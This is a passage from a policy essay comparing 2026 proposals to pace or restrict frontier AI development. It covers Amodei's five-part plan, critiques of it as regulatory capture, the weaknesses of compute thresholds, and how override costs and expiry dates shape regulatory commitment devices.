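Kelly's plan comes closest to the thresholds Bengio and his colleagues want. National-security, health and technical agencies would have six months to define the hazard levels, as health officials already define them for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The hazardous-waste law worked because missing a deadline had a consequence, and Kornbluh mentions none in Kelly's plan.

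The Beyer bill would have the government assign the testers. That would remove a weakness of the White House accord, under which companies choose their own auditors. The expert report for Newsom would revive the duty to be able to shut a model down, which he vetoed in 2024, and would let the state order a shutdown.

Sanders has made the most demanding proposal, a bill unveiled in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban is the hardest measure for a later government to abandon under pressure, but also the hardest to correct if it proves to be a mistake.

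None of these proposals was law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but any bill will still need the president's signature, as the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei published his own outline for legislation the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants to slow it down by law, with five elements:

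1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency would block the training or use of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

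Parekh says that the power to block training is close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase fairly describes how the Commerce Department made his company withdraw Fable in June. LawAI has also called for legislation to give companies due process.

The waiting period is the plan's best commitment device because it depends least on officials' courage. An official who blocks a model has to say it is dangerous and defend that judgement against a company with billions of dollars at stake. A waiting period begins when training ends, and officials only have to judge whether the new model is much more capable than the last one.

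The 60-to-90-day wait might not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. In the group's model, a wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects fights over every decision, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

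Anthropic's conduct shows why Amodei wants a law. The company has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it faces its own version of time inconsistency. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

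Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay within hours. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards. As Parekh observes, Altman and Brockman give the government no role and propose no means of enforcement, so nothing would hold companies to the promise.

### The charge of regulatory capture

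Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argues that tests and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford but businesses that build many small custom models can't.

According to Parekh, the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. The argument about fixed costs is sound, and it would be decisive if the plan also covered small developers. But VandeHei and Allen say that AI safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small models would leave that danger unaddressed, while including them would create the burden Sacks describes.

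David Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei, but while Sacks wants less regulation than Amodei proposes, Karpf wants someone else to write it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can push companies to take more risks. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing it in September, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

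Amodei's motives don't determine whether the rules would work. Some of his positions would also do little to help AI companies capture their regulators. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The greater danger is in the details that companies help to draft, such as who may override a block and on what evidence, because a company could publicly support a strict rule while making sure it is easy to override.

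### When the rule itself is wrong

A commitment device binds a government to its mistakes as well as its good decisions. In Kydland and Prescott's basic case, policymakers know exactly what effect their actions will have. The two economists argue that case-by-case decisions also do badly when policymakers lack that knowledge, but it doesn't follow that a rule written without it will do well. This is a serious difficulty for people who distrust a government because of its record, since the more incompetent they think it is, the more they will want to bind it and the less reason they have to trust it to write a good rule.

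Thresholds based on computing power show how a rule can go wrong. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. The EU's law uses the same figure to presume systemic risk. Sacks said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

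Figures from Bengio and colleagues suggest that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. They report that AI chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times as efficient. If both trends continued for three years, 10²⁵ operations would cost about a third as much, so many more companies would exceed the threshold with models that were no longer remarkable. A developer could also match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about a sixteenth of the computing power, and so build something as dangerous as today's frontier models while staying below the threshold.

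The earlier example shows that a commitment device doesn't have to be this rigid. Blocking a dangerous model was worth 5 and cost 8. Blocking a harmless model also costs 8 but is worth nothing. What the government does with each depends on the cost of overriding the block:

| Cost of overriding the block | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Government overrides it | Government overrides it |
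| 4 | Block stays | Government overrides it |
| 10 | Block stays | Block stays |

A penalty of 4 for overriding the block is enough to keep it in place when the danger is real but still lets the government correct a mistake, whereas a penalty of 10 prevents that correction. Nobody can measure such penalties precisely, and a government may not know which kind of model it faces. But the example gives a reason to prefer rules that officials can override in public, with published reasons and perhaps a vote, to rules that they can override quietly or not at all.

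Legislators can also limit mistakes by giving a law an expiry date. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, puts a three-year limit on its override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also make large developers publish safety reports and report accidents to the federal testing centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

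An expiry date on a ban on state laws returns power to the states if Congress does nothing, but with an expiry date on a safety rule, the companies it binds would only have to stall until it expired. The US assault weapons ban ended this way in 2004, when Congress let it lapse after ten years. In the terms of the example, a rule no longer needs to be overridden once it expires, and companies that know the date can invest in anticipation of it.

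A compulsory review, like those under the Clean Air Act, is safer because the old standard stays in force until officials replace it. Because AI changes much faster than air pollution, officials could review an AI threshold every year and raise or lower it as tests improve.

Setting no rule for the government in advance also risks error. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects policymakers to try to slow AI at some point whether or not anyone has prepared, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has designed a better one. The Commerce Department's order against Fable supports his view. A rule written in advance may be wrong, but legislators can debate it, and companies can read it before they invest.
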